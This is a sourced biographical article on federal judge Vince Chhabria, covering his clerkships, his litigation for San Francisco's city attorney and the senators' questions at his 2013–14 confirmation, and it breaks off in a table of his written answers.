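# Vince Chhabria: from San Francisco city attorney's office to federal judge

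## Education, clerkships and private practice, 1991 to 2004

Vince Chhabria is a judge of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, a federal trial court whose district includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley. He took office in March 2014, becoming the first person of South Asian descent to serve as a federal judge in California. Many people outside the law know him for *Kadrey v. Meta*, his June 2025 ruling on a suit by authors whose books Meta had used to train its AI models. He had spent nine years defending and advancing San Francisco's policies in court, and his nomination in 2013 raised questions about whether he would set aside the causes he had argued for and whether he would decide only what each case required. According to *In the Arena*, a 2017 profile in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, he had never expected to be a judge, and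 someone had once told him that his work would disqualify him.

### How the federal courts work

Most federal cases start in a district court, where a single judge handles the case from the first filing to the verdict. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, which covers a group of states called a circuit and usually sits in panels of three judges. California and several other western states belong to the Ninth Circuit, the largest. The Supreme Court is above the circuits. It chooses which cases to hear and turns most away.

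Carolyn McHugh, a Utah appeals judge whose nomination came up on the same afternoon as Chhabria's, told Senator Orrin Hatch that appeals judges defer on questions of fact to the jury or trial judge, who heard the witnesses and could judge whether to believe them. She said they owe no such deference on questions of law, where they correct the trial judge's error and then ask whether it did any harm. A district judge's findings of fact are therefore harder to overturn than the judge's reading of a statute. Her testimony appears in *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments* (2017), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of hearings from the autumn of 2013.

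The higher courts also control the lower ones through precedent. *Questions for the Record* (Grassley and Chhabria, 2013), a set of written questions from senators and the nominee's replies, follows the standard rule that Supreme Court decisions bind every lower federal court and a circuit's decisions bind the district courts inside that circuit. One district judge's ruling binds no other judge, though others may find it persuasive. When Senator Ted Cruz asked in what circumstances Chhabria would overrule a precedent, he answered that as a district judge he never would. District judges have no authority to do so, but they have more room when no precedent settles the point. Chhabria wrote that he would then start from the words of the statute or regulation and, if those were unclear, turn to comparable rulings from the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit, other circuits and other district courts.

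Federal judges hold office for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment, which it rarely attempts. Hatch pointed out that a nomination hearing is probably the last time senators can hear directly from the nominee. That explains much of the effort they put into examining a nominee's past.

A few procedural terms matter for Chhabria's later work as a lawyer and judge. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending. A judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the parties have no real dispute about any fact that matters. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of a group. The judge must approve any settlement because most members of the group take no part in negotiating it.

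A law clerk is a lawyer, usually a recent graduate, who researches and drafts for one judge for about a year. The clerk reads what both sides have filed, works out which side has the better argument, and often writes a first draft of the ruling, though the judge makes the decision. Many ambitious graduates clerk once or twice, but few do it at all three levels of the federal courts, as Chhabria did.

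### Politics, then law school

Chhabria earned his bachelor's degree in politics at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He belonged to Merrill College, one of its residential colleges, and graduated in 1991, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Senate confirms UCSC alumnus Vince Chhabria as U.S. District judge*. Ballotpedia's *Vince Girdhari Chhabria* records that he earned honours in both the major and its oral examination. His law degree is from the University of California, Berkeley.

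He then worked in politics for about three years, all of it for Lynn Woolsey, a Democrat who won a seat in the House of Representatives in 1992 for a district just north of San Francisco. Short accounts of his life tend to flatten this period. Stanford Law School's *Vince Chhabria*, for example, has him spending three years as a legislative assistant in Washington. The fuller chronology is in the Federal Judicial Center's *Chhabria, Vince Girdhari*, the entry in the federal judiciary's own biographical directory, and there he moves back and forth between campaigning and legislating:

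| Year | Post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Campaign field coordinator | Petaluma, California |
| 1993–1994 | Legislative assistant | Washington, D.C. |
| 1994 | Deputy campaign manager | Petaluma, California |
| 1995 | Legislative assistant | Washington, D.C. |

Chhabria helped elect Woolsey, worked in her office, came home to help her keep her seat, and then returned to her office. These are the only campaign jobs in his official biography, and he held them before he had any legal training. They show that he had a party allegiance in his early twenties, but they are poor evidence of how he would read a statute two decades later. Many federal judges have similar jobs on their résumés.

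He entered Berkeley's law school, then called Boalt Hall, in 1995 and graduated in 1998 as a member of the Order of the Coif, an honour society for students near the top of their class. He also worked on the school's main journal of legal scholarship, which is run by students, who choose and edit the articles and check every citation. He seems to have been an ordinary member in 1996–97, judging from that year's board in the California Law Review (1997). On the masthead for 1997–98 in the California Law Review (1997), he appears to have been one of several associate editors, ranking below an editor-in-chief and a long list of section editors. Senator Barbara Boxer, who had recommended Chhabria to President Obama, made the post sound more senior than it was when she introduced him to the committee as "the associate editor" of the journal.

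### Three clerkships

Chhabria's first job after law school, from 1998 to 1999, was clerking for Charles Breyer, a district judge in San Francisco on the court Chhabria would later join. President Bill Clinton had appointed Breyer the year before. A trial court clerk sees cases from start to finish, including disputes over documents, motions to dismiss, objections during testimony, guilty pleas and sentencings. Much of the work is keeping cases moving. When Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, asked Chhabria in 2013 how he would manage his caseload, his answer seemed to reflect this experience. He said he would read each case as soon as it was filed, promptly bring the lawyers in to agree on a schedule, and watch for abuse of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence to the other.

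The following year he moved up to the Ninth Circuit to clerk for James Browning, who had sat on that court since 1961 and had been its chief judge for twelve years. An appellate clerk works from a written record and two sets of briefs, and has to ask how much deference the trial judge's ruling deserves before asking whether it was right. The work teaches a future trial judge that an appeals court can do little with an unexplained ruling but will usually uphold careful findings of fact. A clerk also learns how many appeals there are and how little time judges can give to most of them, a subject Chhabria took up a few years later.

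He then worked briefly at Keker & Van Nest, a San Francisco litigation firm, before clerking at the Supreme Court. The Federal Judicial Center and Ballotpedia date his time at the firm to 2001, while the Daily Journal says he was there from 2000.

In 2001 he went to Washington to clerk for Justice Stephen Breyer, Charles Breyer's older brother, for the term that began that October. It was his most prestigious clerkship, but in one respect the furthest from a trial judge's daily work, because Supreme Court clerks spend much of their time on petitions asking the Court to hear cases that the petitioners lost in lower courts. The Court accepts only a small fraction of these petitions, often because two circuits have interpreted the same federal law differently.

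According to Boxer, Chhabria came to see during this year how much the district court matters to "the uniform administration of justice". Boxer did not elaborate. One plausible explanation is that a Supreme Court clerk reads many petitions, nearly all of which the Court will refuse, and so sees that most disputes end in the lower courts. If people in different courtrooms are to get the same law, trial judges have to supply most of the consistency.

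The remark came from Chhabria's sponsor at a friendly moment in the hearing, so it deserves some caution. But one of his own written answers fits it. Grassley asked how he would use the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which set a recommended range of punishment for each offence and which judges have been free to depart from since 2005. Chhabria replied that he would start from them and give them substantial deference, because a sentence should not depend on which judge a defendant happens to draw. Justice Breyer had helped to write those guidelines in the 1980s, as a member of the commission that produced them. Whether Chhabria picked up the view in Breyer's chambers is a guess, though not a wild one. (He also named Breyer, along with Chief Justice William Rehnquist, among the judges whose qualities he would try to copy.)

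Chhabria cited his clerkships during his confirmation. Senator Grassley said he had spent his "entire legal career as an advocate" and asked what would be hardest about becoming a judge. Chhabria wrote that he did not expect the change to be difficult, because he had spent three years as a clerk analysing cases neutrally instead of arguing for one side, and he thought he had taken to it well. This is a fair correction of Grassley's premise, but only limited evidence that the change would be easy. A clerk analyses cases neutrally but isn't responsible for the result, and by 2013 Chhabria's last clerkship was eleven years behind him and he had done a great deal of advocacy since.

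### Criminal defence at Covington & Burling

After his Supreme Court clerkship, he returned to San Francisco and worked from 2002 to 2004 in the local office of Covington & Burling, a firm with its roots in Washington. He worked mainly on criminal defence, according to *Vince Chhabria*, his profile on Harvard Law School's faculty pages. Neither that profile nor Stanford Law School's names a client or case from the period, though both describe individual lawsuits from his later work for the city. This is not very surprising, since he was a junior lawyer at a large firm and good results for clients under criminal investigation often go unpublicised.

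More is on record about his pro bono (unpaid) work. Senator Al Franken, who chaired the hearing, credited him with building pro bono relationships between Covington and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, which recruits private firms to take civil rights cases. Franken also credited him with building one with the Marin County public defender's office, which represents criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. When Franken asked what he had learned from this work, Chhabria said that some of his "most gratifying" cases had been for people without the money to hire a lawyer, and that what mattered was getting their side presented effectively in court. Sitting judges cannot take pro bono clients, so he said he would encourage other lawyers to do so.

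In both his defence work and his pro bono work, Chhabria opposed the government. Neither tied him to a public cause as his city cases later would. He spent the next nine years as a government lawyer.

In 2004, Chhabria publicly opposed a proposed national rule that would let lawyers cite "unpublished" rulings in any federal appeals court, for whatever persuasive value they had. Federal appeals courts decide most of their cases in these short rulings, which explain the outcome to the parties but do not bind the court in later cases. At the time, the Ninth Circuit generally did not let lawyers cite them in briefs. Chhabria (2004) made his argument in *Proposed Fed. R. App. P. 32.1*, a letter to the judiciary's rules committee dated January 26. He wrote on Covington's letterhead but presented himself as a former clerk at all three levels of the federal courts.

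He conceded that courts sometimes left a ruling unpublished when it should have counted as precedent, and that two unpublished rulings from the same circuit occasionally seemed to conflict, but he thought the courts could fix those problems themselves. His main argument was about how judges would react to the new rule. Federal caseloads had grown sharply over several decades, largely because Congress had made federal matters out of crimes and disputes that used to belong to the states, and the appeals courts coped by issuing short unpublished rulings. If lawyers could cite those rulings, judges would start writing them as carefully as published opinions, and a serious backlog would follow. Or judges might protect themselves by cutting the rulings to a single sentence, and litigants who cared deeply about their cases would never learn why they had lost.

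The letter is short and gives no figures, so its force depends on how much the reader trusts a former clerk's sense of how judges behave. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, lists it as number 253 in its index of public comments, alongside letters from judges and practising lawyers. The letter is still useful because Chhabria does not appear to be arguing for a client. At 34, he saw nothing second-rate in a ruling that settled one dispute, explained the result to the parties and set no precedent for other cases. In 2006 the Supreme Court adopted the rule he had opposed, and lawyers may now cite any unpublished federal appeals ruling issued since the start of 2007.

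## Lawyer for the City of San Francisco, 2005 to 2014

Chhabria joined the San Francisco City Attorney's office in 2005. San Francisco's voters elect both its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, and its City Attorney, who acts as the government's lawyer. Dennis Herrera held that post throughout Chhabria's time there. His staff lawyers, called deputy city attorneys, defended the city and its laws against lawsuits and sometimes sued in the city's name. In the second half of 2010, according to headlines on the City Attorney of San Francisco's *News* page, the office obtained a court order restricting 41 members of two street gangs, closed a nightclub after a fatal shooting, defended the city's ranked-choice voting and settled with Office Depot for $4.25 million over discounts the company had failed to give.

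Chhabria was a deputy on the government litigation team for all nine years. From 2011 he was also co-chief of appellate litigation, according to Ballotpedia, though his Harvard Law School profile gives his title as just "Chief". He was handling major appeals well before then.

A deputy city attorney doesn't choose which laws to defend. The supervisors or the voters pass a law, and a deputy gets the case when someone sues over it. Most of Chhabria's cases are therefore weak evidence of what he believed, though they are better evidence of how he argued.

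### The health care case

In July 2006 the Board of Supervisors unanimously passed the Health Care Security Ordinance. Part of it created a city-run health programme, soon renamed Healthy San Francisco, for uninsured residents, with priority for those on low and moderate incomes. The litigation concerned only the other part, which required employers to spend a minimum amount on their workers' health care. This requirement applied to businesses with 20 or more employees and nonprofits with 50 or more. It covered anyone who worked in the city at least ten hours a week and had been with the employer for ninety days, except some managers and supervisors.

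The amount depended on hours worked. At the time of the appeals court's 2008 ruling on the ordinance, businesses with 20 to 99 employees, and the nonprofits, owed $1.17 an hour, while businesses with 100 or more owed $1.76 (Fletcher, 2008, *Golden Gate Restaurant Association v. City and County of San Francisco*).

If a restaurant with 40 employees has a server who works 30 hours a week, she works 390 hours in a 13-week quarter, and the restaurant must spend 390 × $1.17, or $456.30, on her health care. If it already pays $300 a quarter for her insurance, it can keep that insurance and pay the city the remaining $156.30. With 150 employees, the restaurant would have to spend $686.40 on her at the higher rate, so it would pay the city $386.40.

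Employers could also meet the requirement in other ways, such as by paying into a health savings account or reimbursing medical bills. When they paid the city, their uninsured workers who lived in San Francisco could join the city programme free or at a discount, and their other workers got a city account that reimbursed their medical costs.

The Golden Gate Restaurant Association, a trade group, sued in November 2006. Its director, Kevin Westlye, considered the payments extremely burdensome for many smaller restaurants, according to California Healthline's *S.F. Asks Court To Reject Case Challenging Health Care Effort*. The association's legal claim was preemption. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state and local law. Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself, and it came close to doing so in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA,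 which governs private employers' pension and health plans. Congress wanted to protect workers from employers who mismanaged the funds, and to spare employers a different set of benefit rules in each state. So ERISA displaces any state or local law that "relate[s] to" an employee benefit plan.

Read literally, those words would cover almost anything, and much of the case was about how broadly to apply them. On December 26, 2007, six days before the spending requirement was due to begin, district judge Jeffrey White sided with the restaurants and blocked the requirement. The next day, the city asked for a stay, an order suspending his ruling during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit granted one on January 9. It saw a "strong likelihood" that the city would win, as quoted on the City Attorney of San Francisco's *Golden Gate Restaurant Association* page. Employers had to start paying while the appeal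 continued.

The restaurants argued that an employer who paid the city was in effect running an ERISA plan. Fletcher, writing for a unanimous panel of three, disagreed. He reasoned that Congress regulated plans because an employer who manages a benefit fund can abuse its discretion over the fund, whereas an employer under the ordinance just calculated a payment from the hours worked and paid it, much as it does when it withholds income tax. The federal Secretary of Labor, who supported the restaurants, argued that the city's health programme was itself an ERISA plan. Fletcher answered that taxpayers paid for most of the programme and that it would exist whether or not any employer contributed. The Secretary's argument was also awkward for the restaurants because they had told the trial court that they "wholeheartedly" supported the programme.

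They also argued that the ordinance related to the plans employers already had. White had relied on a 1992 Supreme Court decision against a District of Columbia law that made employers give injured workers the same level of health coverage as their existing plans provided. What an employer owed under that law depended on the benefits in its plan, while the San Francisco ordinance considered only the dollars spent and would have worked just as well if no employer in the city had a plan. The ordinance might tempt an employer to put more money into its own plan instead of paying the city, but the Supreme Court had held in 1995 that such indirect economic pressure was permissible.

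That left the question of whether paying the city was a real alternative. In 2007 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and nearby states, had struck down a Maryland law requiring very large employers to spend 8 per cent of payroll on health insurance or pay the shortfall to the state. The law affected only Wal-Mart. Its workers would have got nothing from a payment to the state, so no sensible employer would choose to make one, and the Fourth Circuit concluded that the law really forced Wal-Mart to change its health plan. Fletcher's panel neither adopted nor rejected that reasoning. San Francisco workers did get something when their employer paid the city, and the restaurants had offered no evidence that employers felt compelled to change their plans. (By May 2008, 734 employers had chosen to pay the city, though Fletcher wrote that the decision did not depend on this.)

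The distinction is reasonable, but the city's opponents did not accept it. When the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2009, Gibson Dunn (2009), a law firm that had represented business groups against the ordinance, wrote that the ruling conflicted with the Maryland decision and that Supreme Court review was now more likely. In *Golden Gate Restaur, et al v. City and County SF, et al*, Fletcher defended the refusal and described the employers' payment as "what amounts to a tax".

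The Supreme Court declined to take the case on June 28, 2010. By then, according to the City Attorney of San Francisco, the programme served more than 53,000 people. Declining a case is not a ruling on its merits, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling remained precedent in the western states and the Maryland ruling in its own circuit.

The 2008 decision was probably Chhabria's biggest win as an advocate. He was the only city lawyer named on the opinion, alongside three lawyers from a private firm who represented labour unions on the city's side. They faced the Labor Department, the US Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups, two of which had hired Covington & Burling, the firm he had left in 2004.

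### The cell phone warnings

San Francisco passed the first American law requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones, but eventually had to abandon it. The 2010 version required shops to post each model's "specific absorption rate", a measure of how much radiofrequency energy the body absorbs from the phone. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued. The supervisors rewrote the law in July 2011, removing the absorption rates and the word "radiation".

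The new version required a poster, a fact sheet for every buyer and a sticker on display materials. The poster and fact sheet showed human silhouettes with red and yellow circles spreading from a phone into the body. The fact sheet noted that the World Health Organization had classified radiofrequency energy as a possible carcinogen. The back listed tips from the city, such as using a headset and limiting children's calls.

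CTIA argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making shops deliver the city's message. Courts have tended to uphold laws that require businesses to disclose facts, such as the ingredients in food, if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", a phrase from a 1985 Supreme Court decision. A law that makes a business pass on the government's opinion has to meet a much stricter test.

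In *CTIA* (Alsup, 2011), the trial court's ruling, Judge William Alsup rejected the industry's preemption argument because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited phone emissions but had not taken over regulation of what shops tell their customers. On free speech grounds, he blocked the poster and the stickers and ordered the city to remove the silhouettes, which he found "too much opinion and too little fact". He would allow the fact sheet if the city added that every phone sold in the country met the FCC's limits, and that "possible" was a weaker category than "probable" or "known". He noted that the World Health Organization's list of possible carcinogens had 267 entries, including coffee and pickled vegetables.

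Both sides appealed, and the city lost the part of its case it had won. In *CTIA* (2012), three Ninth Circuit judges held that even the corrected fact sheet contained more than facts, because it included the city's recommendations, which customers could take as the city's opinion that phones were dangerous. The FCC considered phones within its limits safe, and the city conceded that there was no evidence that they caused cancer.

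The judges issued a four-page, unpublished ruling, the kind of short, non-precedential decision that Chhabria had defended in his 2004 letter. Because the rule he had opposed had since taken effect, other lawyers could cite the ruling.

The full court refused to rehear the case in February 2013, and that May the city agreed to abandon the ordinance. Wiley Rein's *San Francisco Abandons Unconstitutional Cell Phone Ordinance in Settlement with Wireless Industry* (2013), a press release from CTIA's law firm, says the settlement saved the city's taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees. The firm also wrote that the appeals judges had found the whole scheme "unfounded", a word that does not appear in their ruling. The judges wrote that, on the record before them, they could not call the corrected fact sheet purely factual and uncontroversial, and that the statements required by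 the ordinance as passed were "even more misleading and controversial". Harvard Law School lists the case among those Chhabria defended but does not mention the city's defeat. Neither ruling names the lawyers, so it's hard to tell how much of the argument was his.

### The Vatican resolution

In March 2006 Cardinal William Levada, a former archbishop of San Francisco who headed the Vatican's office for doctrine, directed the city's Catholic agencies to stop placing children for adoption with same-sex couples. The city's supervisors unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution in response that same month. In it they denounced "hateful and discriminatory rhetoric", complained that a foreign country was meddling in the city's customs, mentioned that Levada's office used to be the Inquisition, and urged the local archbishop and Catholic Charities to defy him.

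The Catholic League, a national advocacy group, and two Catholic residents sued under the Establishment Clause of the First Amendment, which bars the government from favouring a religion and, as courts read it, from officially disapproving of one. The trial judge dismissed the suit. Paez (2009), writing for three appeals judges in *Catholic League v. San Francisco*, agreed with her. The Ninth Circuit then voted to rehear the case en banc, which in that circuit usually means before eleven judges. Chhabria represented the city at both stages of the appeal.

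Shortly before the new argument, the judges asked whether the plaintiffs had standing, an issue neither side had raised. A federal court has jurisdiction only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury, and offence alone usually doesn't count. The city could have tried to end the case on that ground, but it conceded standing, reasoning that otherwise nobody could challenge a resolution making Catholicism the city's official religion. Five judges rejected the concession, which they could do because the parties cannot give a court jurisdiction by agreement. The vote count comes from *Catholic League v. San Francisco*, cited here as Kleinfeld, Silverman and Graber (2010) after the three judges who wrote opinions.

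| Judges | Could the plaintiffs sue? | Was the resolution constitutional? | Vote on the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman, Thomas, Clifton | Yes | Yes | Uphold |
| Kleinfeld, Bybee, Ikuta | Yes | No | Reverse |
| Graber, Kozinski, Rymer, Hawkins, McKeown | No | Did not decide | Uphold |

The city therefore won eight to three, although only three judges had found the resolution constitutional. In his 2013 written answers (Grassley and Chhabria), Chhabria pointed out that the other five judges in the majority had hinted at differing views on its constitutionality.

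The dispute on the merits was whether the supervisors had attacked discrimination or a church. Under the Supreme Court's test at the time, a government act needed a secular purpose, could not mainly advance or inhibit religion, and could not entangle the government too deeply in religious affairs. The city argued that a reasonable reader would know about its 41 other resolutions on discrimination against gay people, whose targets included Russia, Florida, various celebrities and a football team. It also argued that the supervisor who introduced this one was known to be Catholic. Silverman accepted the argument about the other resolutions. He wrote that adoption is a matter of civil law and that officials may answer a church that takes a public position on it, even if their answer is "insolent, stupid, or worse". He would have seen the case differently if the supervisors had told the cardinal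 to change his views on transubstantiation.

Kleinfeld called the city's argument "bizarre" because few residents could name a supervisor's religion or had read 41 resolutions. He wrote that the supervisors were free to declare same-sex couples equally fit to be parents, but that nearly everything else in the text was about the Catholic Church. His reading fits the words themselves better, and the city relied heavily on context. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

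The concession on standing is more revealing than the result, because defence lawyers seldom pass up an argument that would end a case without a ruling on what their client did. Herrera may have made the decision, or it may have been a tactical attempt to win on the merits, but it is consistent with Chhabria's later claim that he could think objectively as an advocate.

### Tobacco, guns, wages and marriage

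The Harvard Law School list also includes the city's defense of its 2008 ban on tobacco sales in drug stores. Philip Morris argued that the ban violated free speech by stopping shops from advertising cigarettes they could no longer sell, but it lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2009. Walgreens argued that the ban violated equal protection because it exempted supermarkets and big-box stores that also contained pharmacies. A state appeals court ruled in 2010 that the city had no rational basis for the distinction, and the supervisors then extended the ban to those stores. Chhabria also defended an ordinance that made landlords pay relocation money to some evicted tenants. A state appeals court upheld it in 2006, rejecting the landlords' argument that California law preempted it. The list also includes a due process challenge to the city's red-light cameras but does not give the result.

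In 2005, San Francisco voters passed Proposition H, which banned residents from keeping handguns and banned all gun sales in the city. The National Rifle Association and several residents sued, and in January 2008 a state appeals court held that California law preempted the measure. A later suit challenged the city's rules on locking up handguns at home and on selling hollow-point bullets. The Ninth Circuit refused to block those rules in March 2014, the month Chhabria became a judge. His law school profiles omit the gun litigation, and his role in it is less clear than in the health care or Vatican cases.

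Besides having him defend ordinances, Herrera put him on a task force that brought suits for the city. He was lead counsel in several of its cases against businesses that had not paid the minimum wages and benefits San Francisco law required. Harvard Law School does not name the employers or give the outcomes. In these cases he took the side of workers against companies, and he later handled disputes between workers and companies as a judge.

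The city also joined two couples' lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco against Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. Chhabria was on the city's legal team. Judge Vaughn Walker struck the measure down on August 4, 2010, after a full trial. The City Attorney of San Francisco said that day that the city's arguments and evidence had given the ruling a "key assist", though the couples' lawyers had led the case. The state's leaders declined to appeal, so the measure's sponsors did. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the sponsors had no standing, which left Walker's decision in force without settling whether other states could ban same-sex marriage. Chhabria had also argued publicly for same-sex couples' right to marry, and senators asked him about this after President Obama nominated him in July 2013.

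## The case for and against him at his confirmation, 2013 to 2014

President Obama nominated Chhabria on July 25, 2013, to the seat that Judge Susan Illston had vacated. The Senate took more than seven months to confirm him, and Obama had to nominate him twice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 25, 2013 | First nomination |
| September 25, 2013 | Hearing before the Senate Judiciary Committee |
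| November 14, 2013 | Committee approves him, 13 to 5 |
| November 21, 2013 | Senate makes it easier to end debate on nominations |
| End of 2013 | Senate returns the nomination without a vote |
| January 6, 2014 | Second nomination |
| January 16, 2014 | Committee approves him again, 13 to 5 |
| March 5, 2014 | Senate votes 57 to 43 to end debate, then 58 to 41 to confirm |
| March 7, 2014 | Chhabria receives his commission |

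In the Daily Journal article *Senate committee approves San Francisco deputy city attorney's judicial bid*, Robinson (2013) reported a different count for the first committee vote, 12 to 5, with three Republicans and all the Democrats in favour. The committee had ten Democrats, so those supporters add up to 13, the figure in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2013).

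Of the four nominees at the September hearing, only Chhabria drew a vote against him that November. In January the committee approved two other nominees to his court, James Donato and Beth Labson Freeman, by voice vote, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2014). Patrick Leahy, the committee's chairman, still told the Senate on March 5 that none of four pending nominees, including Chhabria, was controversial. The other three had passed the committee by voice vote both times. In the same speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Executive Session* (2014), Leahy blamed Republicans for delaying all four "for no good reason". Hatch had argued at the hearing that the full Senate was about 45 per cent ahead of its average yearly pace for confirming judges.

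### The change to cloture

Senators can keep debating a nomination until the Senate votes for cloture, which ends debate and allows a final vote. Until November 2013, cloture on a nomination took 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators could block a nominee with majority support. Formally amending the rule looked even harder, because ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of those voting. The Congressional Record (2013), the official transcript of Congress, shows that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, had the chair confirm this on November 21.

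The Democratic majority overturned a ruling by the chair on how the existing rule worked, which took only a simple majority. This set a precedent that a simple majority could end debate on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court. Senators called the maneuver the "nuclear option".

Chhabria's 57 votes for cloture in March 2014 were therefore enough, though they were three short of the old threshold. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* lists 53 Democrats, two independents and two Republicans (Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski) in favour. Two other Republicans, Lamar Alexander and Mark Kirk, opposed cloture but voted to confirm him. One Democrat missed the confirmation vote, so the total in favour was 58, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Vince Girdhari Chhabria to Be United States District Judge* (2014).

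Chhabria might still have been confirmed under the old rule. On February 25 the Senate had voted only 55 to 42 for cloture on Donato, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of James Donato to Be United States District Judge* (2014), even though no committee member had asked for a recorded vote against him. Some Republicans were probably protesting against the new procedure and might have voted differently under the old one. The confirmation vote is a better measure of opposition to Chhabria himself. On the day it confirmed Chhabria, the Senate also confirmed Pedro Delgado Hernandez, a nominee to the federal trial court in Puerto Rico, by 98 to 0.

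### What his supporters told the committee

The hearing covered all four nominees in about an hour. Franken, Hatch and Mike Lee of Utah were the only committee members who came. Hatch was standing in for Grassley, who sent written questions afterwards.

The American Bar Association had unanimously rated Chhabria "well qualified", its highest rating. All four nominees that day had the same rating. The association assesses nominees' competence, integrity and temperament, not ideology, so the rating had little bearing on Grassley's later objections.

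Boxer relied more on letters, which she quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee record. Twenty-five former Supreme Court clerks, who she said held very different views, called Chhabria "someone whose foremost loyalty is to the rule of law" and wrote that he focused on precedent and the facts of each case. The San Francisco Chamber of Commerce, which Boxer described as a former adversary, praised his "deep respect for the boundaries of the law" and his respect for both sides of a dispute. San Francisco's police chief said he had defended the department effectively and handled its cases objectively and fairly.

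The Chamber's letter is probably the most useful of these, since it came from an organisation that had opposed him. The police chief was describing his own department's lawyer. The clerks could speak to how Chhabria reasoned, and as a politically mixed group they had less reason to vouch for a partisan, but people who sign such letters tend to be friends or admirers.

Three Asian American and South Asian bar associations also wrote in support. Chhabria's father had come from India and his mother from Quebec, and he joked at the hearing that her side of the family had been "a little bit ignored in this nomination". According to Leahy, his appointment made him California's first Article III judge of South Asian descent. Article III judges have life tenure, so the description excludes magistrate and bankruptcy judges, who serve fixed terms. The National Asian Pacific American Bar Association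 (NAPABA, 2014) counted him as the third South Asian American federal district judge in the country.

Hatch politely raised the main doubt about Chhabria at the hearing. He asked how Chhabria would move "from the role of an advocate with strongly held personal views" to that of a judge. Chhabria answered that judges must set aside their personal views and any they had formed while arguing earlier cases. He added that good advocates keep an open mind and recognise the strengths of the other side's arguments. Hatch recalled a brilliant Salt Lake City judge who had seemed to favour certain lawyers, and warned the nominees not to let their own views affect how they judged a case. He then promised to support Chhabria and the other two nominees on the panel.

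In March Hatch voted against cloture on Chhabria and then against confirming him. The same day he voted to confirm Delgado Hernandez, which suggests he wasn't protesting procedure, although his earlier "present" vote on cloture for Donato might suggest he was. Roll calls don't record reasons, but Chhabria's written answers, which came after the hearing, may have changed Hatch's mind, or Hatch may have followed Grassley.

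### Grassley's objections

Grassley doubted that Chhabria could "set aside his policy preferences and long record of liberal advocacy", according to a news report on the November committee vote, reposted by the Christian website SermonAudio. He objected to Chhabria's work for the city in cases about handguns and adoption by same-sex couples, and said Chhabria had "tried to stifle religious expression" in the Catholic League case.

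Chhabria's supporters could easily reply that a deputy city attorney does not choose the policies he defends. The news report noted that Grassley cited only Chhabria's legal work. But Grassley's earlier written questions had quoted two of Chhabria's public statements, which made a stronger case against him than the lawsuits did.

In an interview on National Public Radio, Chhabria had said that in his "own personal view" bans on same-sex marriage violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He had also predicted that same-sex couples would eventually be able to marry everywhere in the country because "history is on our side". Since he had called the view personal, he could hardly attribute it to a client. *Courts Wrongly Continue Bias Against Gays*, an article he had co-written, described constitutional law as resting on "reason applied to current circumstances, not custom or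 belief". That sentence was about how judges should read the Constitution in general, so it could matter in cases unrelated to marriage. Grassley had good reason to ask about it, since precedent leaves some cases open.

Grassley also asked about Chhabria's membership in the American Constitution Society, a progressive lawyers' group, but said there was nothing wrong with belonging to it.

### His written answers

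Chhabria's replies in Grassley and Chhabria are careful, as nominees' answers usually are. He drafted them, sent them to Justice Department officials and revised them after hearing the officials' comments.

On the radio interview, Grassley asked how "history being on your side" would affect Chhabria's decisions if the Supreme Court upheld state bans on same-sex marriage. Chhabria answered that he would faithfully apply such a ruling whatever his own views. That fully answers the question, but the question was an easy one, because a district judge would have had no choice. Grassley did not ask what Chhabria would do while the Supreme Court had yet to rule, when his own view could have made more difference. (The Court struck down the bans in 2015, so he never had to keep this particular promise.)

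Grassley then asked whether the Constitution's meaning changes with circumstances, as the article seemed to imply. Chhabria answered directly that the meaning changes only by formal amendment, and that judges apply fixed words and principles to current circumstances. He added that the public's understanding of the text when it was adopted plays a "critical role". This view is hard to reconcile with the article's dismissal of custom and belief, which he did not explain. He cited *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 decision that struck down Washington's handgun ban, but only for its method of interpretation, and none of the written questions concerned the city's gun cases.

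His weakest answer concerned the Vatican resolution. The city had argued that the supervisors were denouncing discrimination rather than Catholicism. Grassley asked what limited that argument, and whether a city could also denounce the church for refusing to ordain women. Chhabria described how the appeals judges had divided, declined to prejudge the hypothetical case and wrote that his past advocacy would play no part in his decisions, but he never gave a limit. He could have used Judge Silverman's distinction between civil matters and theology, under which criticism of an all-male priesthood would probably go too far. Nominees have good reason not to commit themselves on future cases, but Grassley had also asked about an argument Chhabria had already made in court.

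He was more direct about clergy. When Grassley asked whether they could refuse to officiate at a particular couple's wedding, Chhabria quoted from the decision in the Proposition 8 case, which he had helped the city argue. Judge Walker had ruled that no member of the clergy would have to perform a marriage against his or her beliefs. Chhabria also cited a Supreme Court decision protecting a religious group's right to shape its own faith and mission.

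Chhabria offered his record as a lawyer as evidence that ideology would not drive his decisions. He wrote that he had never let personal views interfere with his advocacy or his advice to clients, and that his colleagues and opponents would confirm that he respected the other side. This offers only limited reassurance, because he agreed with the city's position on same-sex marriage and didn't have to set his own views aside to represent it.

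Grassley and Cruz put many shorter questions to him, and his answers to those were just as uneven.

| Senator | Question | Chhabria's reply | Did it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassley | Should a judge ever favour one party? | Never | Yes |
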